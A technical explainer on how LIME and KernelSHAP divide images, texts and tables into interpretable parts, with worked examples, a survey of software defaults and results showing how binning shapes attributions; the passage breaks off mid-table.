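# Interpretable input representations in perturbation explanations: superpixels, words and feature bins

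## How a perturbation explanation divides an input into parts

To produce a perturbation explanation of one prediction by a machine-learning model, an analyst alters the input and records how the output changes. The analyst does not need access to the model's internals. The two best-known methods are LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), from 2016, and KernelSHAP, from 2017. Both give each part of the input a score, and readers take a high score to mean that the part pushed the model towards its answer.

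A photograph is a grid of pixels, and a single pixel means nothing to a reader and hardly affects the model's output. Before either method can start, someone has to decide how to divide the photograph into parts and what counts as removing one.

Let $f$ be the model and $x$ the input, so that the explanation is of the number $f(x)$, for instance the probability of the class "dog". A perturbation explanation divides $x$ into $M$ parts. In an image, these are usually superpixels, connected groups of pixels that a segmentation algorithm has joined by colour, texture or position. In a text, they are usually words. In a table, they are the features, with numerical features represented as ranges of values, or bins. Sokol and Flach (2020) give a reason for using bins in *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, which is that people think of "high sugar content" rather than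 70 grams per 100.

A presence vector $z$ is a list of $M$ ones and zeros, with a 1 for each part that is kept and a 0 for each part that is removed. Since $f$ takes images or texts as input, not presence vectors, a mapping $h_x$ turns each $z$ into an input that $f$ accepts. The all-ones vector returns $x$ itself. For any other vector, how $h_x$ removes parts depends on the data. In a text, it can drop the word. An image model needs a value for every pixel, so $h_x$ paints over the missing superpixel with a fill such as grey. In a table, a zero means that the feature's value lies in some other bin, and $h_x$ must pick a value from there. The parts and the rule for switching each one off make up the interpretable representation.

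These parts need not be the features the model computes with. A text classifier may use word embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that no reader could interpret, while the explanation switches whole words on and off.

### LIME on an image with four superpixels

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME. Its steps are easiest to follow on a picture small enough to do by hand. Take a photograph of a dog on grass with a ball beside it, and an $f$ that gives it a probability of 0.90 for "dog". (The outputs here are inventions, chosen to keep the arithmetic short.)

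LIME first runs a segmentation algorithm over the photograph. Suppose it returns four superpixels: the dog's head, its body, the ball and the grass. Real algorithms seldom cut so conveniently. LIME then draws presence vectors at random, greys out the parts marked 0, and sends each resulting picture to $f$. Suppose it draws these seven:

| $z$ (head, body, ball, grass) | Greyed out | Output of $f$ | Weight |
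|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | nothing | 0.90 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 1, 1 | head | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| 1, 0, 1, 1 | body | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1, 1, 0, 1 | ball | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | grass | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | head and body | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | ball and grass | 0.84 | 0.25 |

Pictures closer to the original get larger weights. LIME computes the weights as $\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is a distance from the original and $\sigma$ sets how fast the weight falls off. The table uses the cosine distance between $z$ and the all-ones vector, with $\sigma = 0.25$, as *Explainers in the Wild* (Hepburn and Santos-Rodriguez, 2021) does for one of its comparisons. When $k$ of four parts remain, this distance is $1-\sqrt{k/4}$, which gives rounded weights of 1, 0.75 and 0.25 for four, three and two remaining parts. The distance depends on the number of parts greyed out and ignores their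 size, so greying out the grass, which may cover half the picture, gives the same distance as greying out the ball. The way the picture is divided into parts therefore determines which pictures count as close to the original.

LIME now fits a surrogate, a simple model that imitates $f$ on these seven pictures. The usual surrogate is linear,

$$g(z) = w_0 + w_1 z_1 + w_2 z_2 + w_3 z_3 + w_4 z_4,$$

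and LIME picks the coefficients that make the weighted sum of squared errors, $\sum \pi(z)\,(f(h_x(z)) - g(z))^2$, as small as possible; $\pi(z)$ is the weight from the table. Here the fit gives 0.54 for the head, 0.19 for the body, 0.01 for the ball and 0.07 for the grass, with an intercept of 0.09. Those four coefficients are the attributions, and a program would colour the head bright green.

The head's coefficient of 0.54 is slightly larger than the 0.50 drop in $f$ when only the head is grey. The difference comes from the row where the head and body are both grey. There $f$ drops by 0.80, more than the 0.65 total of the two separate drops, so each region partly compensates for the loss of the other. A linear surrogate has no term for the pair, so it can only spread the extra drop over the coefficients it has.

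Real images have many more than four parts, and a reader cannot take in a score for each. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore limited the explanation to $K$ parts, which they selected with Lasso (a form of regression that drives weak coefficients to zero), and then refitted the weights on those parts alone. With 5,000 samples, explaining a random forest's prediction took under three seconds on a laptop, while explaining one from Google's Inception image network took about ten minutes. The network's labels for one picture were "electric guitar" (probability 0.32), "acoustic guitar" (0.24) and "Labrador" (0.21). LIME explained each label separately, using the same superpixels and $K = 10$, and showed that the network had labelled an acoustic guitar as electric because of the fretboard.

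### The same format in KernelSHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, observed that LIME and five other methods all produce explanations of the form $g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z_i$, a base value plus one number for each part that is present. They argued that the numbers $\phi_i$ should be the Shapley values of cooperative game theory. The Shapley value of part $i$ is the change in the output when part $i$ is added, averaged over all possible orders of adding the parts one at a time.

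KernelSHAP gets these values from a weighted linear regression much like LIME's. It drops LIME's penalty on complexity and replaces the distance weights with

$$\pi(z) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z|}\,|z|\,(M-|z|)},$$

where $|z|$ is the number of parts kept. With four parts this gives 0.25 when one or three remain and 0.125 when two remain. For the full and the empty vector the weight is infinite, which forces the surrogate to match $f$ exactly at both ends. LIME carries no such guarantee: in the dog example its surrogate gives the untouched photograph 0.92 before rounding, where $f$ gives 0.90. KernelSHAP also handles absence differently in principle. Lundberg and Lee define the output for a partial input as the model's expected output given the features that remain, which in practice they approximate, for instance by averaging over values from the data.

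"A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions" proves that only one set of attributions satisfies three properties, one of which is that the attributions and the base value sum to $f(x)$. The proof takes the mapping $h_x$ as given, so it determines how to divide the prediction among the parts but not which parts to use.

Limits on computation often determine how finely an input is divided. Four parts allow 16 presence vectors, and fifty allow about $10^{15}$. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021), a survey of explanation methods for language models, describes $h_x$ as a way to join several tokens into one feature so that KernelSHAP has fewer features to score. A reader who sees the scored phrases may not realize that their boundaries were chosen to reduce computation.

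### The parts set the question

Suppose the segmentation had returned two superpixels for the dog photograph instead of four: the whole dog, and everything around it. The table shows that greying out the dog lowers the output from 0.90 to 0.10, and greying out the surroundings lowers it to 0.84. A surrogate fitted to these three pictures gives the dog 0.80 and the surroundings 0.06. Although the model, photograph and fill are unchanged, the dog's score differs from the sum of the earlier scores for its head and body (0.74), and the explanation no longer shows that the head mattered most. Neither explanation is wrong, because the first measures how much the head contributes when the body may or may not be present, while the second measures the contribution of the whole dog.

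KernelSHAP's values also depend on how the picture is divided. If $f$ gives 0.05 to a completely grey picture, the Shapley values for the two-part division are 0.795 for the dog and 0.055 for the surroundings. They add up to 0.85, the difference between $f$'s outputs for the original and the grey picture, as the theory requires. Because this division treats the dog as a single part, there is no separate value for its head.

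A perturbation explanation can score only the parts into which the input was divided. Sokol and Flach write that an interpretable representation "defines the question that the explanation answers". They also complain that researchers commonly reuse a representation from earlier work without asking whether it suits the case. The standard software makes this easy by supplying a default when the user does not provide one.

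Some reasons for a prediction can't be expressed in a given representation. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The tint covers the whole image, so no pattern of present and absent superpixels can express that it was the reason for the label. LIME would still return scores for such a photograph, because a linear fit always produces them.

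The best-known demonstration in "Why Should I Trust You?" worked because snow occupies a region of a picture, so superpixels can isolate it. The researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 images in which every wolf stood on snow and no husky did. They showed ten predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course, first without explanations and then with them. The number who named snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25, and the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3. If the classifier had relied on the photograph's overall brightness, which superpixels can't isolate, the explanations might have looked just as clear but taught the students very little.

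The faithfulness test in the same paper calls for similar caution. Ribeiro and colleagues trained sparse logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten words for any one review, and LIME recovered more than 90% of those words. That is good evidence for the sampling and the fitting, but the test could not have exposed a bad division into parts, because the models' features and the parts LIME scored were both words.

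### Explanations by removal before LIME

Earlier methods also removed parts of the input and observed the output, and each divided the input in its own way. In 2008 Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Igor Kononenko explained predictions on tabular data by replacing the value of a feature and comparing the model's outputs, so the parts were the columns of the table. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, used coalitional game theory to compute the contributions of feature values, with sampling to avoid a calculation whose running time grows exponentially. KernelSHAP clearly builds on this work.

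Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, tested whether a network located the object in an image or only used the surrounding context. They slid a grey square across the image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a tennis ball, covering the dog's face made that probability drop sharply, and the network's answer became "tennis ball" as long as the ball stayed visible. Each part is the area the square covers at one position. The parts overlap, and the square removes only one at a time, so the resulting probability map doesn't show whether two regions can replace each other.

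The size of the square already set the granularity, meaning the number and size of the parts. An appendix to *Grad-CAM* (2016), a paper on a different method of highlighting image regions, compares occlusion maps made with squares from 10×10 to 90×90 pixels and chooses 35×35 as a good compromise between sharpness and smoothness, a judgement about how the map looks. The fill also varied early on. According to *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016), a 2014 variant replaced the plain grey with random pixel values, which are less likely to introduce a new feature that the network responds to.

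For text, *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, by Martens and Provost, looks for a minimal set of words whose removal changes a document's class. The paper applies this method to a system that keeps advertisements off objectionable web pages. For one page, the set had six words, including "adult", "enter" and "welcome". "Welcome" seemed odd until the researchers recalled that adult sites often open with a welcome notice asking visitors to confirm their age. The method gives the words no scores, but its result still depends on how the text is divided, because a search over single words cannot return a phrase as a unit.

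LIME's contribution in 2016 was to represent images, texts and tables in one format, a vector marking which parts of the input are present. By fitting a surrogate model to these vectors, the same code could explain a model's predictions on any of the three, as long as someone specified the parts.

### Measures for comparing explanations

There is usually no known correct explanation to compare against, so researchers use a few measures to see what else changes when they change the parts. The dog photograph can illustrate all of them.

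Local fidelity is how well the surrogate reproduces $f$ on the perturbed inputs. Researchers often report it as R², the share of the variation in $f$'s outputs that the surrogate accounts for, with a maximum of 1. The four-part surrogate has a weighted R² of 0.99. The two-part surrogate has an R² of 1, but only because three coefficients can always fit three pictures exactly. A higher R² is therefore a weak reason to prefer one division over another.

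*RISE* (2018) introduced insertion and deletion scores, along with an explainer based on random masks. It justified the scores by arguing that comparing an explanation with boxes drawn by people cannot establish whether the explanation found the true cause of the model's decision. For deletion, we remove the parts from highest to lowest attribution, plot $f$'s output after each removal, and take the area under the curve. A low area is good, because the output should fall early. For insertion, we start from an empty picture and restore the parts in the same order, so a high area is good. Suppose $f$ gives 0.06 when only the ball is left and 0.60 when only the head is left. Removing head, body, grass and ball in turn gives outputs of 0.90, 0.40, 0.10, 0.06 and 0.05, starting with the full picture, for an area of 0.26. Restoring them in that order gives 0.05, 0.60, 0.84, 0.90 and 0.90, starting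 with the empty picture, for an area of 0.70.

Both scores depend on choices similar to the ones they are used to test. According to *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022), the original deletion test replaced pixels with a constant, such as black or an average colour, while the insertion test started from a blurred copy of the image. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) argues for deletion over insertion because deletion starts from the real image, while its version of insertion starts from a black image far from the real one. It scored its own explainer on 1,000 ImageNet photographs at several grid sizes, and insertion improved as the grid size fell. Spread-out maps restore more secondary evidence along with the main object. Changing the granularity can therefore change the score even when the explainer and the model stay the same.

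Spearman correlation compares two rankings and ranges from 1 for identical order to −1 for reversed order. If one explanation ranks the parts head, body, grass, ball and a second ranks them head, grass, body, ball, the correlation is 0.8. Jaccard overlap compares two sets by dividing the number of members they share by the number of distinct members across both. The top two parts are {head, body} in the first explanation and {head, grass} in the second. These sets share one of three distinct parts, so the overlap is 0.33.

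Both measures work only if the two explanations scored the same parts, so they can't be used when the superpixels differ. Hepburn and Santos-Rodriguez had this problem with distorted photographs, because noise or blur can change the segmentation without changing the model's prediction. They gave every pixel the score of its superpixel and summed the squared differences in score between the two pictures, pixel by pixel. This method works for any pair of divisions, but each superpixel contributes in proportion to its area, so disagreement about a wide stretch of grass can outweigh disagreement about a small face.

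Seed noise is the change in an attribution when the same explainer runs again on the same input with new random samples. If the draw in the example had missed the picture with head and body both grey, the head's score would have been 0.50 instead of 0.54. A shift of that size after a change of segmentation therefore can't be attributed to the segmentation. In practice, the size of seed noise depends mostly on the number of samples. Ribeiro and colleagues considered LIME fairly robust to it because of the weighting, whereas *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) cites later work that found high variance in LIME when there were too few samples. To address seed noise in KernelSHAP, that paper provides confidence intervals for the attributions and a rule for automatically choosing how many samples to draw.

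## What the standard software does by default

An analyst who runs a LIME package with its default settings gets parts that the package's programmers chose. The best-known is lime, a Python package by Marco Tulio Ribeiro, first author of the 2016 paper. Here, "lime" means the software and "LIME" means the method. The settings below come from the source code of version 0.2.0.1 (June 2020).

### Images

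By default, lime divides a picture with Quickshift, an algorithm that groups nearby pixels of similar colour. It calls the version in scikit-image, a Python library for image processing, but with its own values for three settings.

| Software | `kernel_size` | `max_dist` | `ratio` |
|---|---|---|---|
| lime 0.2.0.1 (2020) | 4 | 200 | 0.2 |
| scikit-image 0.17.2 (2020) | 5 | 10 | 1.0 |
| VisuaLIME | 5 | 6 | 0.7 |

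According to pydocs' *quickshift* reference, raising `kernel_size` or `max_dist` gives fewer superpixels, and raising `ratio` gives colour more weight relative to position. So lime's `max_dist` of 200 lets Quickshift join pixels that scikit-image's 10 would keep apart, and its `ratio` of 0.2 favours position. lime's code contains no explanation for any of its three values. VisuaLIME, a separate implementation of the method, uses a third set of values, and its programmers call the right choice "highly use-case specific".

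None of these settings specifies the number of superpixels, so the user learns how many there are only after the segmentation has run. With lime's default values, one photograph was divided into 68. Quickshift also uses random numbers to break ties, and lime picks a new seed for every explanation unless the user fixes one, so two runs on the same picture can start from slightly different superpixels.

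Users can supply another algorithm, but the wrapper code drops any setting that algorithm doesn't recognise, without a warning. For example, if a user asks Quickshift for 50 parts with `n_segments`, a setting that belongs to a different algorithm, Quickshift runs with scikit-image's defaults instead. The user gets neither the 50 parts nor lime's usual division.

By default, the software fills a removed superpixel with that superpixel's average colour, which removes texture but keeps colour. In the dog photograph, the grass would turn flat green instead of the grey used in the worked example. A superpixel that was already nearly uniform hardly changes, so it will tend to get a score near zero even if the model relies on it. For example, a patch of even snow still looks like snow, so a classifier that recognises wolves by the snow behind them could well still predict "wolf". The user can instead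 choose a single colour for all removed parts with the `hide_color` option.

To fit the surrogate, lime makes 1,000 versions of the picture. The first is the original, and in each of the others every superpixel has an independent 50% chance of being removed. With 68 superpixels, nearly every version lacks between 22 and 46 of them. The surrogate is therefore fitted to practically no pictures with only one superpixel missing, although many readers would interpret a score as the effect of removing that superpixel alone.

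The distance weights also differ from the published formula because the code takes the square root of the formula's result, so the weights fall more slowly with distance. With the default $\sigma$ of 0.25, the dog pictures with three and two remaining parts would get weights of 0.87 and 0.50 instead of 0.75 and 0.25.

Although lime scores every superpixel, its display function by default marks only the five with the largest positive scores. Superpixels that count against the label have negative scores, which are in the results but not marked in the default image.

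Some users override these settings. Example code in Snyk's *lime.wrappers.scikit image.SegmentationAlgorithm* sets `kernel_size` to 1, paints removed parts black and raises the number of samples to 10,000. Others may get Quickshift without using lime, because it is also the default in Xplique's *Kernel Shap*, a separate implementation of KernelSHAP for images. Its documentation warns that how the image is divided strongly affects the quality of the explanation.

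### Text

For text, lime splits at every run of characters other than letters, digits and underscores (in code, the pattern `\W+`). The apostrophe counts as a break, so lime splits "It isn't bad, and the ending isn't dull." into "It", "isn", "t", "bad", "and", "the", "ending", "isn", "t" and "dull". Punctuation and emoji fall between the pieces, so lime never removes or scores them. It is case-sensitive and treats "Please" and "please" as different words. Chinese and Japanese are written without spaces between words, so a whole clause can become one piece.

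The `bow` option, short for "bag of words", controls how lime handles repeated words. It is on by default, so lime treats all occurrences of a word as one part and deletes them together. The example sentence then has eight parts. Deleting "t" produces "It isn' bad, and the ending isn' dull", which damages both negations. The explanation has a single score for the pair, so it can't show that the first negation affects the model's output and the second doesn't.

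With `bow` off, each word position is a separate part, so the sentence has ten parts. The program also replaces each removed word with the string "UNKWORDZ", or another string the user supplies, instead of deleting it. Because the switch changes both the parts and the fill, a difference in scores between explanations with `bow` on and off could come from either.

Ribeiro advises turning the switch off only if the classifier uses word order. Nearly every current language model does, so following this advice for those models means changing the package's default. DIANNA's *Source code for lime_text*, a wrapper around lime's text explainer, turns the switch off and keeps the splitting pattern. DIANNA and lime can therefore divide the same review into different parts for the same model, before either has drawn a sample. ELI5, a library with its own version of LIME for text, ignores word position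 by default.

The bag-of-words rule also affects how to read the word scores. In his introduction to the package, Ribeiro explains a classifier's prediction that a newsgroup post belongs to the class "atheism" with probability 0.57. The words "Host" and "NNTP" (a protocol for newsgroups) have scores of 0.14 and 0.12, and he subtracts them to predict a probability of 0.31 without the two words. That prediction is for a post with every occurrence of both words removed, including any in the body of the message.

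lime samples text differently from images. For each of 5,000 samples, it first picks how many words to remove, with every number from one to all of them equally likely, and then picks which ones. For a sentence of eight distinct words, about an eighth of the samples contain only punctuation, though the distance weighting gives these samples almost no influence. The surrogate is also fitted to far more single-word removals than it would be to single-superpixel removals in an image.

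### Tables

Numerical features go through the most steps. By default, lime cuts each one at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the training data, so each of the four bins holds about a quarter of the rows. Suppose the cuts for age are 28, 37 and 48, ages in the data range from 17 to 90, and the prediction to explain is for someone aged 37.

First, lime replaces the person's age, 37, with a bin labeled "28.00 < age <= 37.00". The bin includes its upper limit, so lime now treats this person the same as a 29-year-old but differently from a 38-year-old.

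Next, lime draws a bin for each column of each perturbed row, with probabilities that match the training data. It draws each column separately, so one row may combine an age under 28 with thirty years of work experience. It then writes a 1 in the presence vector if the drawn bin is the person's own and a 0 if it's any of the other three.

To turn each drawn bin back into an age, lime samples from a normal distribution with the mean and standard deviation of the training ages in that bin, cut off at the bin's limits. The rows could look like this (the sampled ages are inventions):

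| Drawn bin | Entry for age in $z$ | Age the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| none (original row) | 1 | 37 |
| 28 to 37 | 1 | 31.42 |
| up to 28 | 0 | 22.70 |
| above 48 | 0 | 61.05 |

The surrogate receives only the middle column, so it can't distinguish a 0 that stood for an age of 22 from one that stood for 61. A 1 means only that the age is between 28 and 37. About 1,250 of the 5,000 rows have a 1, and in nearly all of them the model receives a new age from that range, whereas a superpixel that is kept in an image retains its original pixels. Only the original row is certain to contain 37. The score therefore describes membership in the group aged 28 to 37, not the effect of being 37, because the program discarded the exact age at the first step.

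The explanation is also less local than the name LIME suggests. The default width of the weighting function grows with the number of columns, and a row in which every feature has moved to another bin still gets a weight of 0.41, compared with 1 for the original row.

Users can choose deciles instead, which gives ten narrower bins but leaves only about 500 of the 5,000 rows in the person's own bin. The entropy option fits a small decision tree to one feature at a time and uses the tree's thresholds as cuts, for at most eight bins. The package's tests include both quartile and entropy cuts for the iris data, a standard set of flower measurements. The quartile cuts for petal length are 1.60, 4.35 and 5.10 centimetres, so petals of 1.7 and 4.0 share a bin. The entropy cuts are 2.45, 4.45, 4.75 and 5.15, and the cut at 2.45 puts those two petals in different bins. Entropy cuts are based on the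 labels in the training data, so the model's output may change at other values.

Repeated values can reduce the number of bins. If more than three quarters of the rows have a capital gain of zero, all three quartile cuts are zero, and lime merges them, leaving two bins. Repeated values also expose what looks like a mistake in the code. If a column counts household members, its minimum is 1, and more than a quarter of the rows have a 1, the lowest bin contains only the value 1, but lime converts that bin back to 0. The model then receives households with no members, and lime fits the surrogate as if those rows were typical of a one-person household.

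Ribeiro's list of planned work on the tabular design includes better alternatives to binning, with the comment that "we may just want to treat features as continuous", and better ways to sample around an instance. But quartile binning, already the default in an older edition of the LIME documentation, has remained so. InterpretML, a library that offers several explanation methods, passes the user's settings to lime's tabular explainer, so a user who gives none also gets quartiles.

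### The R package and shap

*Package 'lime'*, the manual by Hvitfeldt, Pedersen and Benesty built on 6 November 2024, describes the R package lime as a port of the Python package. It isn't an exact copy, and the introduction to version 0.4.0 on RDocumentation says that porting the code line by line was not the aim.

For tabular data, the R package also uses four quantile bins by default. The user can change the number of bins, make them equally wide, or turn binning off and sample from an estimate of the feature's density. There is no option for entropy-based bins. To turn a bin back into a number, the R package samples uniformly across the bin, while the Python package samples around the bin's mean. Explanations from the two packages can therefore show the same label, such as "28 to 37", but be based on different sampled ages.

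The R package splits text at the word boundaries of the Unicode standard, which keep "isn't" whole. It divides images with SLIC, another superpixel algorithm, which takes a target number of parts. A function in the source file *plot image* lets users preview the superpixels before computing any scores, and its default target is 50. Removed parts turn grey unless the user picks another colour.

The shap package, from Scott Lundberg, who co-wrote the KernelSHAP paper, makes these choices more explicit. In version 0.46 (June 2024), an object called a masker defines the parts and the rule for removing them. The standard masker for tables treats each column as a part, without binning. A column that is present keeps its exact value, so an age of 37 stays 37, and an absent column takes values from a background sample of up to 100 rows. For text, the parts are the tokens of the model's own tokenizer,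 which may be fragments of words, and a removed token is replaced by the tokenizer's mask token if it has one. For images, the masker repeatedly halves the picture into rectangles, and the user must choose the fill for removed areas, such as a blur or a fixed colour. The package's implementation of KernelSHAP needs only background data, but a user who wants superpixels must write the function that removes them.

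### Defaults that appear only in the code

A user can learn about some of lime's defaults from the descriptions that come with it, while others require reading the program.

| Default in lime | Description for users |
|---|---|
| Quartile bins | Listed as an option, beside decile, entropy and custom bins |
| New values sampled inside a bin | None |
| Bag of words | Explained, with advice on when to turn it off |
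| Quickshift and its three settings | None, only a note that the user may supply an algorithm |
| Average colour of each superpixel as fill | Missing online, inaccurate in the source |
| Square root in the distance weights | "Exponential kernel" |

The entry for the fill matters most because the fill determines what "removed" means in every image explanation. The online LIME documentation describes `hide_color` only as "TODO". The newer source code includes a description of the fill as the mean colour of the image, but the code a few lines below computes a separate mean for each superpixel. A researcher who relied on the description would therefore report the wrong fill. LIME's *Python Module Index*, in another edition of the documentation, has entries for text and tables but none for images.

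The description of the tabular explainer is similarly misleading. According to it, the explainer perturbs numerical features with draws from a normal distribution scaled to the training data, but this is true only when the user has turned binning off. The option `sample_around_instance` is meant to centre the draws on the instance, so someone explaining the prediction for the 37-year-old might select it to keep the perturbed ages close to 37. The option has no effect with the default bins, and the program gives no warning.

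## How the choice of parts enters the mathematics

Drawing more samples reduces the seed noise in LIME's explanations but not the influence of the parts. For simple models, a short calculation gives the exact size of that influence. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) proved that the coefficients of LIME's tabular explainer converge to fixed values as the number of samples grows, and gave a formula for those values that includes the bins. Damien Garreau and Dina Mardaoui later did the same for text and images. The coefficients below are these limits, so none of the differences between them come from sampling.

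The limits leave out the penalty on large coefficients that lime adds by fitting its surrogate with ridge regression. *GLIME* (2023) writes LIME's objective as an average over presence vectors. In that form, the penalty's strength is a constant divided by the number of samples, so it weakens as the sample grows. Garreau and von Luxburg saw practically no effect from the default penalty of 1 with 5,000 samples, but the coefficients visibly shrank when they raised it to 1,000.

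### The edges of a single bin

Suppose a table has one numerical feature $x$, whose values run evenly from 0 to 100, and a model outputs 1 when $x > 50$ and 0 otherwise. The instance to explain has $x = 55$. The surrogate is $g(z) = w_0 + w_1 z$, where $z$ is 1 if a sampled row is in the same bin as the instance and 0 otherwise.

Since $z$ has only two values, so does the surrogate: $w_0$ for every row outside the bin and $w_0 + w_1$ for every row inside it. The constant with the smallest squared error over a group of rows is the mean of the group. Therefore

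$$w_1 = \text{mean of } f \text{ inside the bin} - \text{mean of } f \text{ outside the bin}.$$

The distance weights don't change this, because lime computes them from $z$ and all rows in a group get the same one. Here is the result for four bins that contain 55:

| Bin | Mean output inside | Mean output outside | Coefficient | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 100 | 1 | 0 | +1.00 | 1.00 |
| 50 to 75 | 1 | 0.33 | +0.67 | 0.33 |
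| 33.3 to 66.7 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 to 60 | 0.25 | 0.67 | −0.42 | 0.17 |

The model and the instance are the same in every row of the table. With lime's default quartiles, the bin is 50 to 75, and a reader would conclude that the value of $x$ supports the prediction. With three equal bins, $x$ seems irrelevant, and with the bin from 20 to 60 it seems to count against the prediction. Each coefficient correctly shows whether the average output is higher inside the bin than outside. But a reader can't tell from any of them what would happen if this instance's $x$ fell a little (at 50, the output drops to 0).

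The coefficient does not settle quickly as the number of bins increases. Five, seven or nine equal bins all put 55 in a bin centred on 50, so the coefficient is 0. Ten bins put it between 50 and 60, which gives a coefficient of +0.56.

The table is based on rows spread evenly within each bin. The lime package instead draws them from a truncated normal distribution, which puts fewer rows near the edges. If the other two bins are 0 to 20 and 60 to 100, this changes the last coefficient from −0.42 to about −0.50 but not the other three. The shap package uses no bins and would give $x$ a score of 0.5, the output at exactly 55 minus the average output.

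### What is proved about bins

lime samples each column separately, so the difference of means also holds in a table with many features. For $p$ equally likely bins per feature and a wide weighting function, Garreau and von Luxburg's formula for feature $j$ is

$$\beta_j = \frac{p}{p-1}\big(\mathbb{E}[f \mid x_j \text{ in the instance's bin}] - \mathbb{E}[f]\big).$$

The overall mean $\mathbb{E}[f]$ includes the rows inside the bin, which make up $1/p$ of the total. The factor in front corrects for this, so the result is the mean inside the bin minus the mean outside it. Under lime's default weights, both become weighted means, with more weight on rows that share more bins with the instance.

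Reassuringly, a feature that the model ignores gets a coefficient of zero whatever the bins are. If the model is a sum of smaller models, its explanation is the sum of their explanations.

Bins have a less welcome effect when the model is linear. The explanation's coefficient for a feature is then the feature's slope times a factor that depends only on the bins and the sampling within them. This factor is the mean of the feature in the instance's bin minus the average of its means in the other bins. Take $f(x) = x$ on the range from 0 to 100. With quartiles, an instance at 55 gets $62.5 - 45.8 = +16.7$, and one at 45 gets −16.7, although the slope is 1 everywhere. With five bins, both instances fall in the central bin and get 0. Garreau and von Luxburg produced this cancellation with a linear model of ten features. The explanation's coefficients were clearly different from zero with four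 bins, and all were close to zero with five.

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) had earlier found a similar problem in *Explaining the Explainer*, which analysed a simplified tabular LIME with bins from a normal distribution and weights based on the actual distance between rows. For a linear model, each coefficient is proportional to the model's slope for that feature, by a factor that depends on the edges of the bin containing the instance. A poor choice of the weighting function's width could make an important feature vanish from the explanation. In default LIME, that width no longer affects a linear model's coefficients, so only the bins and the sampling within them can make such a feature vanish.

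Two instances that share a bin in every feature get the same explanation, apart from noise from the random seed. With the bin from 20 to 60, for example, instances at 25 and at 55 both get −0.42, although the model outputs 0 for one and 1 for the other. Explanations are therefore stable while an instance moves within its bins, but they can change completely when it crosses an edge. The surrogate also can't match the model exactly at every instance in a bin unless the model is constant there. More bins would help if the exact value matters, and Garreau and von Luxburg also mention turning binning off.

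Bins can give a feature a nonzero attribution because of the model's output far from the instance. Suppose a model has two features with four bins each, and outputs 1 in one of the sixteen cells and 0 in the others. For an instance in that cell, each feature gets an attribution of 0.25 under a wide weighting function. If the instance is instead three bins away in the second feature but in the same bin of the first, the model outputs 0 there and in every neighbouring cell. The first feature still gets 0.25, because the average over its bin includes the distant cell. Garreau and von Luxburg found this artefact with a regression tree fitted to a single bump. They expect it to be less visible with many features, since few instances then line up with a given cell.

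### From a value to a zero and back

As in the age example, lime turns each value into a bin and each bin into a 1 or a 0. Both mappings are many-to-one, so a presence vector doesn't determine a row, and lime picks one at random. The surrogate can therefore fit only the average output over all the rows that share a presence vector. In the example, the R² for the bin from 50 to 75 is 0.33 because the rows marked 0 include outputs of both 0 and 1, which no choice of coefficients can separate.

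Sokol and Flach point out that images and texts don't have this problem. Once the fill and the way of splitting the text are fixed, each presence vector produces exactly one picture or sentence. Each picture or sentence also comes from exactly one presence vector, except where lime's mean-colour fill leaves a uniform superpixel unchanged.

For tables, the program can avoid this problem by sampling rows in the original table, computing their bins and presence vectors, and recording which vector belongs to which row. It then never has to convert a presence vector back into a row. The drawback is that the new sampling scheme must explicitly keep the samples near the instance, which drawing presence vectors already did, at least in principle.

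### Two binned features and the rows outside

Sokol and Flach also solved the least-squares problem for two binned features. Each row now has one of four presence vectors: (1,1), (1,0), (0,1) or (0,0). Let $n_{11}$, $n_{10}$, $n_{01}$ and $n_{00}$ be the number of rows with each, and $n$ the total. Let $\bar y$ be the mean output over all rows, $\bar y_1$ the mean over rows where the first feature is in the instance's bin, and $\bar y_2$ the same for the second feature. The best coefficients satisfy

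$$\begin{aligned}
w_0 + \tfrac{n_{11}+n_{10}}{n}\,w_1 + \tfrac{n_{11}+n_{01}}{n}\,w_2 &= \bar y,\\
w_0 + w_1 + \tfrac{n_{11}}{n_{11}+n_{10}}\,w_2 &= \bar y_1,\\
w_0 + \tfrac{n_{11}}{n_{11}+n_{01}}\,w_1 + w_2 &= \bar y_2.
\end{aligned}$$

The first line requires the surrogate and the model to have the same mean over all rows. Each of the other two lines requires the same for the rows in the instance's bin for one feature. If the surrogate has no intercept, $w_0$ and the first line disappear.

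Sokol and Flach conclude from this solution that rows at (0,0) affect only the intercept, because both feature coefficients are multiplied by zero for such rows. They then call all partitions irrelevant except those that directly enclose the instance, and see no benefit in cutting a feature into more than three parts.

A small example is enough to test the conclusion about the rows. Take three bins per feature and one row in each of the nine cells, with the instance in the middle cell. Then one row is at (1,1), two are at (1,0), two at (0,1) and four at (0,0). Let the model output 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 for the first three groups, and change only its output for the four rows at (0,0):

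| Output at (0,0) | $w_1$, $w_2$ with intercept | $w_1$, $w_2$ without intercept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6, 0.3 | 0.6, 0.3 |
| 0.9 | 0, −0.3 | 0.6, 0.3 |

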